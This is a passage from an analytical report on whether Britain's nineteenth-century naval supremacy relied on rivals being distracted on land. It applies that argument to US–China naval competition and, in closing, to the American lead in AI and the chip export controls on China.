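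There is some evidence that Britain deliberately kept its rivals occupied on land. The Belgian settlement gave France's neighbours a shared reason to resist it. In 1887 Salisbury exchanged notes with Italy and Austria-Hungary in which the three powers promised to work together to preserve the status quo in the Mediterranean and the Near East. The notes encouraged Italy and Austria-Hungary to stand up to France and Russia without committing Britain to fight. After 1904 Britain supported France against Germany over Morocco, which made France less likely to come to terms with Germany.

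The years 1864–71 are hard to reconcile with the view that Britain managed the balance of power. In 1863 Palmerston, by then prime minister, told the Commons that anyone who attacked Denmark would not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked it the next year, but Britain stayed out because Napoleon III would not help and the cabinet would not fight the two German powers without a French army. Britain stayed out again when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866.

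In 1870 Britain acted only over Belgium. Lambert writes that William Gladstone, the prime minister, mobilised 50,000 troops and a naval force to secure Antwerp. Gladstone told France and Prussia that Britain would go to war with whichever crossed the Belgian border, and neither did. But Britain did not try to save France from defeat or to stop the new German Empire from taking Alsace.

At the end of these seven years one state was clearly the strongest on the continent, which offshore balancing is supposed to prevent. Benjamin Disraeli, the leader of the opposition, told the Commons in February 1871 that the balance of power "has been entirely destroyed" and that England suffered most from the change. A supporter of Lambert could reply that Britain cared chiefly about the coast of the Low Countries, and that it did protect this coast. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim: Britain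 guarded one part of Europe rather than managing the whole.

Disraeli was also wrong about the navy, at least for the next two decades. France cut its naval budget after its defeat. In the 1870s, the enmity between France and Germany did more to keep British naval supremacy cheap than anything British ministers did. Otto von Bismarck and the German generals, not Britain, had caused that enmity by taking Alsace and part of Lorraine.

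Britain may have divided the continental powers more by accident than by design. It fought the Crimean War to protect the Ottoman Empire. Russia had helped Austria against the Hungarian rebels in 1849, but during the Crimean War Austria threatened to join Russia's enemies. Russia did not forgive this, and Austria had no Russian support against France in 1859 or Prussia in 1866. Those wars helped to produce a Europe in which France and Germany guarded against each other, which no British minister was aiming at in 1854.

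### Crowe on why others put up with a dominant navy

A country can lack challengers because they fear it, or because they are content with what it does. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official with an English father and a German mother, explained how the second could work. He wrote his memorandum, dated 1 January 1907, mainly about Germany, and it runs to some 16,000 words. Crowe (1907), in *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, reasoned in steps:

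- Britain is an island with a large overseas empire, so it cannot survive as an independent country without the strongest navy.
- A navy can reach any coast, which makes Britain "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea". Other countries would naturally fear and resent such a neighbour.
- If they all combined against Britain, it would lose, because it had a small army and imported its food.
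- Britain can prevent this only by following a policy that suits the main interests of most other countries.
- What countries want most is their independence, followed by the freedom to trade. Britain should therefore oppose any state that threatens to conquer others, and it should keep its own markets open.

Crowe thought every country would like to rule the sea itself but, failing that, would rather Britain did so than anyone else. British free trade was part of the reason. By the 1850s foreign merchants could sell in Britain on much the same terms as British ones and use sea routes that the Royal Navy kept free of pirates. They got some of the benefits of British supremacy without paying taxes for it.

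The first half of this bargain, protection from conquest, depends on a threat of conquest. Belgium valued Britain because it feared France, and after 1871 France had reason to value Britain because it feared Germany. If every continental power had felt safe, they would have valued Britain's protection much less. Crowe saw something like this himself, and did not want Germany reduced to a weak power because France and Russia might then dominate the continent and be just as dangerous to the British Empire.

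Crowe's account flatters his own country, as colleagues noticed. Classics of Strategy reports that Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, called the memorandum "most valuable", but that Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, sent Grey a rebuttal. Sanderson thought a country that saw every change as a menace to its interests was nearly as open to criticism as one that saw every change as a chance to gain. The Chinese and the Boers are unlikely to have agreed that British policy matched the wishes of mankind. But Crowe's argument required the consent only of countries with fleets.

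The Boer War gave the great powers an opportunity to act together against Britain. Much of the European public sided with the Boers, and early in 1900 the Russian foreign minister proposed that Russia, France and Germany jointly press Britain to make peace. The German government answered that the three should first guarantee one another's territory in Europe. That would have required France to accept the permanent loss of Alsace and Lorraine, so the plan failed.

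British policy had offended all three publics, but their governments could not combine because France and Germany had a quarrel over land. This is good evidence that the division of Europe protected Britain, and that Britain could not always rely on goodwill. The budget argument describes a different kind of protection, since France had ships in 1900 but no way to work with Germany.

### Counting alliances over five centuries

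Crowe thought that fear of a dominant navy was natural and that good policy had to remove it. Levy and Thompson (2010) think this fear was much weaker. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, they try to explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, although many scholars expected states to combine against the strongest one.

They argue that a large army can cross a frontier, occupy a country, depose its rulers and take its resources. A leading sea power usually has a small army and cares more about markets than about other great powers' land. They quote Norman Angell, a British writer on war and trade, who wrote in 1915 that British "marinism" left other peoples' freedom alone, while German militarism did not. American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post on their article, reprints the passage. Angell was writing during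 a war with Germany, and Indians or Egyptians might have disagreed, but few great powers had to fear a British occupation.

To test the idea, Levy and Thompson compared the European system and its leading land power with the worldwide maritime system and its leading sea power over the last five centuries. For each system, they measured how concentrated power was, whether other great powers allied against the leader, how many did so, and how many allied with the leader instead.

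In Europe the great powers often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate, but at sea such coalitions were much rarer. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson reported in an earlier conference paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), that great powers had combined against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

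Britain between 1815 and 1914 fits the pattern, since no coalition of great powers went to war with it. The American war of 1778–83 does not fit, because France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain while Russia organised neutral countries to protect their shipping from British searches. That case fits Crowe's view better than Levy and Thompson's, because other countries combined against Britain when it interfered with their trade and was losing a war.

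The study covers five centuries, but it has less evidence than that span suggests. Only a handful of states have led the world at sea, and Britain led for much of the period, so much of the finding is about Britain. Alliances also tend to last for years, so if France fails to join a coalition in one decade and again in the next, the second observation adds little evidence.

It is also unclear how far the result is an alternative to the distraction argument. Levy and Thompson give several reasons why great powers ally with a leading sea power, including to gain support against the dominant land power or another old rival. A French government that sought an alliance with Britain because it feared Germany was distracted by a threat on land, but Levy and Thompson would count the alliance as evidence that sea powers are not threatening. The two explanations could be told apart only in periods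 when no continental power feared a neighbour.

The theory also fits poorly with Britain's rivals after 1898. Levy and Thompson expect maritime powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. That describes the English and Dutch wars of the seventeenth century well. But in the years before 1914, Germany, a continental power, built a fleet against Britain, while the two rising insular powers, the United States and Japan, became Britain's friends.

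### What a count of alliances leaves out

David Blagden, a British scholar of international relations, raised two objections in an exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal *International Security* in 2011. He asked whether sea power kept challengers away or whether Britain was simply protected by being an island. Britain had no neighbour to invade and found it hard to land a large army abroad, whatever policy it chose. If geography made Britain look harmless, its ministers and navy deserve little credit. A continental power that gained the strongest fleet also couldn't expect the same tolerance, because it would still have its army.

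The Dutch Republic led the world at sea in the seventeenth century despite having land frontiers, and it built its power on trade. But it is only one case, and its neighbours did attack it. France and England invaded together by land and sea in 1672. Lambert's work suggests that both geography and choice matter. A state usually becomes a sea power of the British kind because it is too small to compete on land, which is partly a result of geography, and it must then keep choosing ships over soldiers.

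Blagden also objected that the study leaves out shipbuilding. A state can respond to a stronger one by finding allies (external balancing) or by building up its own forces (internal balancing). Levy and Thompson mention both when they describe how states respond to a land power, but their test counts only alliances. The choice is defensible, because an alliance has a date and usually a named enemy, whereas governments build warships for many reasons and seldom state them all.

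For British supremacy, though, the missing part is the more important one. Britain's lead depended on the size of other fleets, and those fleets grew in the decades before 1914 without any coalition against Britain:

| Country | Alliance against Britain, 1880–1914? | What it did at sea |
|---|---|---|
| France | No. Its alliance with Russia named Germany and Germany's partners | Built ships for a possible war with Britain in the 1880s and 1890s |
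| Russia | No | Built new battleships, many of which Japan later destroyed |
| Germany | No | Built the second largest fleet in the world after 1898 |
| United States | No | Built the third largest fleet, with Britain as one rival among several |
| Japan | No. It allied with Britain in 1902 | Built a fleet to fight Russia |

Ministers more than doubled the British naval budget between 1898 and 1914 in response to what the right-hand column shows. The middle column alone would suggest that nobody resisted British supremacy in the years the table covers.

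Quarrels on land also did more to prevent a coalition against Britain than to limit shipbuilding. To form a coalition, France and Germany would have had to trust each other, and they could not even agree to send a joint protest in 1900. But each could build ships with only its own shipyards, its own taxes and a parliament willing to pay. In 1900 France, Germany and Russia each had a substantial navy, but British admirals never had to fight all three at once.

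## When would another country's lead depend on its rivals being busy elsewhere?

The closest modern parallel is the United States. It has the world's most powerful navy, and its main naval rival, China, has fourteen neighbours on land. Some American writers have asked whether those neighbours could hold China back at sea as Germany supposedly held back France. At present they do not, because China's land frontiers are mostly quiet and its most urgent military aim, control of Taiwan, requires a navy.

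### Four conditions

The British case suggests that a leader gains from its rivals' distraction under four conditions:

- The rival pays for both efforts from one limited budget. In the earlier budget example, money spent on the army was lost to the fleet, but a government that can borrow or raise taxes may enlarge both.
- The other effort is urgent. A government that can safely neglect its army for ten years is free to build ships first.
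- The leader is spared the other effort. Britain lost this advantage in the American War of Independence, when it had to supply an army across the Atlantic.
- Catching up is slow and costly. Otherwise a rival could close the gap in a few quiet years.

A country's lead depends on a rival being busy elsewhere only if the rival also wants what the leader has. Before 1890 the United States was rich and safe on land but did not want a large fleet.

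How urgent a threat on land seems depends on what the rival's rulers believe. Robert Ross, a political scientist at Boston College, gives two examples in *Nationalism, Geopolitics, and Naval Expansionism* (2018). From 1858 Napoleon III raised the French naval budget by over 30 percent in six years while the army budget stagnated. Between 1904 and 1912 the German naval budget grew by 137 percent and the army budget by 47 percent. Both countries had dangerous neighbours, but their rulers wanted the prestige of a great fleet.

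Ross thinks this neglect of the army contributed to France's defeat in 1870 and Germany's in 1918. That is harder to show for Germany, which still spent most of its military budget on the army. But given these examples, it is risky for a leading naval power to assume that a rival with a threatened land frontier will not compete at sea.

### Proposals to keep China divided

In his 2014 review of Matzke's book, McGrath recommended that the United States make sure China "divides its attention between its maritime and continental interests". He pointed to the great and rising powers on China's borders and wanted American diplomacy to treat them as Britain had treated the Ottoman Empire. He also thought unrest at home might preoccupy China, as revolutions had preoccupied France.

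McGrath also applied the argument to his own country, asking why the United States should keep a massive army and divide its resources, as France had done, if its borders were secure. Without such an army, its position would be more like Britain's. But his Ottoman example suggests that it might still need one, since Britain had to send an army to the Crimea to protect the Ottomans. If the United States encouraged countries near China to stand up to it, they might expect the same help.

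In *China's Naval Nationalism* (2009), Ross predicted that threats on China's land frontiers, and the large army needed to meet them, would do much to limit its navy even without American help, as they had limited the navies of other land powers. He thought nationalism was driving China to build aircraft carriers anyway.

Michael Glosny and Phillip Saunders, two American defence analysts, disagreed with Ross in *Debating China's Naval Nationalism* (2010). They accepted that concerns on land had constrained the Chinese navy for most of the country's history, but thought he had missed how much the threats had changed. China also had more interests overseas as its economy became tied to the rest of the world, which gave it ordinary reasons to want a navy.

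By 2018 Ross had come to agree with them about China's land borders, though he still thought nationalism explained its aircraft carriers. He wrote that none of China's fourteen neighbours could threaten its territory. The Himalayas made a major war with India unlikely, and China's economy was five times the size of India's. Russia had to keep much of its army in Europe, and its defence budget was a third of China's. He thought that, for China, the Russian border was coming to resemble the one between the United States and Canada.

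Ross also put Chinese defence spending at only about 2 percent of national product. Germany spent 3.7 percent in 1913, so China has room to enlarge its navy without cutting its army. The first of the four conditions is therefore weak in China's case, because China's defence budget is not close to its limit.

He saw one large difference between China's rise and the American rise around 1900. Britain gave way in the Caribbean because it faced rivals closer to home, whereas the United States today has no such threat in its own hemisphere and is free to resist China in Asia. He therefore expected more arms races and crises between the United States and China than there had been between Britain and the United States.

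### China's frontiers since the Cold War

Chinese history since the 1960s seems at first to fit the distraction argument well. Chinese and Soviet troops fought along their border in 1969, and both countries then kept large forces there. *When Land Powers Look Seaward*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how China, which was poor, had to put its army first. Its navy mainly supported the troops ashore and had no strategy of its own until about 1988. Once the Soviet Union collapsed, China could turn to the sea.

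In the same years, China's economy also grew quickly enough to pay for modern ships. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the United States appeared willing to protect Taiwan, so China had to plan for a war against the American navy. Any of these changes could have produced a larger fleet. The safer frontier probably mattered mainly because it let China spend its new wealth at sea.

The three scholars counted China's settled borders among its advantages over earlier land powers that tried to become sea powers. Only its borders with India and Bhutan remained in dispute. They found that no modern land power had fully become a sea power, and that France had tried and failed four times, but they thought China had "very likely turned the corner". They saw the separatist movements in Xinjiang and Tibet as the greatest potential distraction. Such movements could tie down troops at home, as fear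 of revolution did in nineteenth-century Europe.

The border with India has since become calmer. In October 2024 India announced an agreement to withdraw from the remaining places where the two armies faced each other. The Week's *China probably seeks to capitalise on deescalating tensions* (2025) reports that the Pentagon believes China wants to use the calm to stabilise relations and keep India from moving closer to the United States. Scroll.in's *China wants to capitalise on decreased LAC tensions* says the same Pentagon report describes India as probably still sceptical of Chinese motives.

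If the Pentagon is right, China is trying to prevent what McGrath recommended. A distracted rival can often make peace with the neighbour that distracts it. France could not make peace with Germany after 1871 without giving up its claim to Alsace and Lorraine, but China and India are arguing over thinly populated mountains, so they have less to give up.

China has also cut its army. The military reform that Xi Jinping began in 2015 removed about 300,000 troops, nearly all from the ground force, according to *China's Military in 10 Charts* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A government that expected a large war on its land frontiers would be unlikely to do this.

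### Chinese and American ships

China now has more warships than the United States, although counts of its fleet differ. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) gives the Chinese navy about 332 ships. An earlier report by the same service, reproduced by Erickson (2025), quotes the Pentagon's figure of over 370 and its forecast of 435 by 2030. The lower figure is more recent, but the difference probably reflects counting methods more than a shrinking fleet. The United States has roughly 290 deployable ships, according to Fox News' *High stakes high seas US China test limits military power*.

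Counting ships favours China because its ships are smaller on average. According to CSIS, China has had more ships than America since around 2014 but is still behind in total tonnage, ship-based missile launchers and experience far from home. The Pentagon expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, compared with America's eleven, according to Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). China had three at the end of 2025, so it would have to build six more in ten years.

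These figures weaken the fourth condition. A carrier fleet is still slow and costly to build, but China has the world's largest shipbuilding industry and can add ships faster than France or Germany could add battleships to match Britain's. It can also use missiles to threaten a stronger fleet more cheaply. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon now lists the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, as China's longest-range anti-ship ballistic missile.

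Such missiles weaken the distraction argument, which assumes that money a rival spends on land forces does not add to its power at sea. That was true of French forts on the German frontier, but Chinese missiles based on land can threaten American ships far out in the Pacific.

China's urgent military effort is also at sea. Its strategy focuses largely on a possible war with the United States over Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service, though the army must also defend China's claims along the Indian border. The preface to the Pentagon's 2025 report, reprinted by Small Wars Journal, places China's main military focus on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. A Chinese government short of money would therefore have reason to protect naval spending first.

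Other problems could still slow the Chinese navy. China last fought a war in the 1970s, and Xi appears to have removed or sidelined more than 100 senior officers since 2022. The commission that directs the armed forces had 11 members when he came to power and now has two, including him. These purges may make the fleet less effective for some years, but they result from Chinese politics rather than threats on the frontier.

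### Distance, allies and the number of powers

In *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Kennedy does not apply the distraction argument to China. He says the Pacific is so vast that a large Chinese navy threatens the United States less than Germany's threatened Britain across the North Sea. He also doubts that China is well placed to win a long competition, because it has less water and fewer other natural resources per person than the United States.

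He thinks the main difficulty is the American allies and partners close to the Chinese coast, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. The United States faces nothing comparable off California. These partners help the American navy operate near China, but they also give China a reason to build a fleet that can push that navy back. In this respect, American policy draws China's attention towards the sea.

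Kennedy is also writing a book about a coming world of three large powers, China, the United States and India. A much stronger India could one day force China to spend more on its land frontier, which would make the British comparison more useful. But he describes India's rise as slow and, for now, not aggressive.

Lambert doubts that offshore balancing suits a dominant power, which is a warning to the United States. According to Barritt and Bosbotinis, he also points out that Britain was one of several great powers and could find partners with large armies, as it did in 1840.

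Bosbotinis suggests that the world is now arguably bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. That leaves fewer countries able to tie China down. CSIS calculates that China spends five times as much on defence as Japan and nearly seven times as much as South Korea. Both can make a war at sea harder for China, but neither could pin down the Chinese army as Germany pinned down the French army.

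The United States may also have to divide its effort. Its borders are secure, as McGrath says, but it has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia. According to CSIS's *What the New National Security Strategy Means for Naval Forces*, the 2025 National Security Strategy gives priority to the Western Hemisphere, but the navy still has to deter China. China can keep most of its fleet near home, so the United States may be the distracted power in the western Pacific, as Britain was in American waters around 1900.

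### A lead in artificial intelligence

In these works, McGrath, Ross and Kennedy compare navies and do not extend the British case to artificial intelligence. Below, this report applies the four conditions to the American lead over China in that field.

Private companies fund most of the development of the strongest AI models from revenue and investment. If the Chinese government had to spend more on its army, Chinese AI companies would not automatically have less to spend. Higher taxes or nervous investors could hurt them, but army spending would affect them less directly than it affects a navy that shares the army's budget. The effect would be more direct if governments took over AI funding.

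A threat on land might even speed up Chinese work on AI, because the same AI model may be useful to an army, a navy and a factory, whereas a battleship could not defend Alsace. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's leaders expect AI to transform warfare and want the armed forces to draw on commercial advances.

American companies do not have to pay for an army, but neither do Chinese ones, so the third condition gives the United States little advantage. Catching up in AI is hard because training the strongest models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and chip factories take years to build. But companies can catch up more easily by adopting published methods or building on openly released models, whereas a navy that copied a battleship's design still had to build the ship.

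A shortage of chips could produce a gap between American and Chinese models, so a measured gap would not show that China was distracted. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions resemble the 1856 ban on a Russian fleet in the Black Sea more than the German threat to France, since both the restrictions and the ban were meant to deny a rival the means to compete.

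The Black Sea ban collapsed once France was too busy to help enforce it. The American controls also depend on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need. If the comparison holds, a crisis that occupied those allies could weaken the American lead, even if China had no trouble on its own frontiers.
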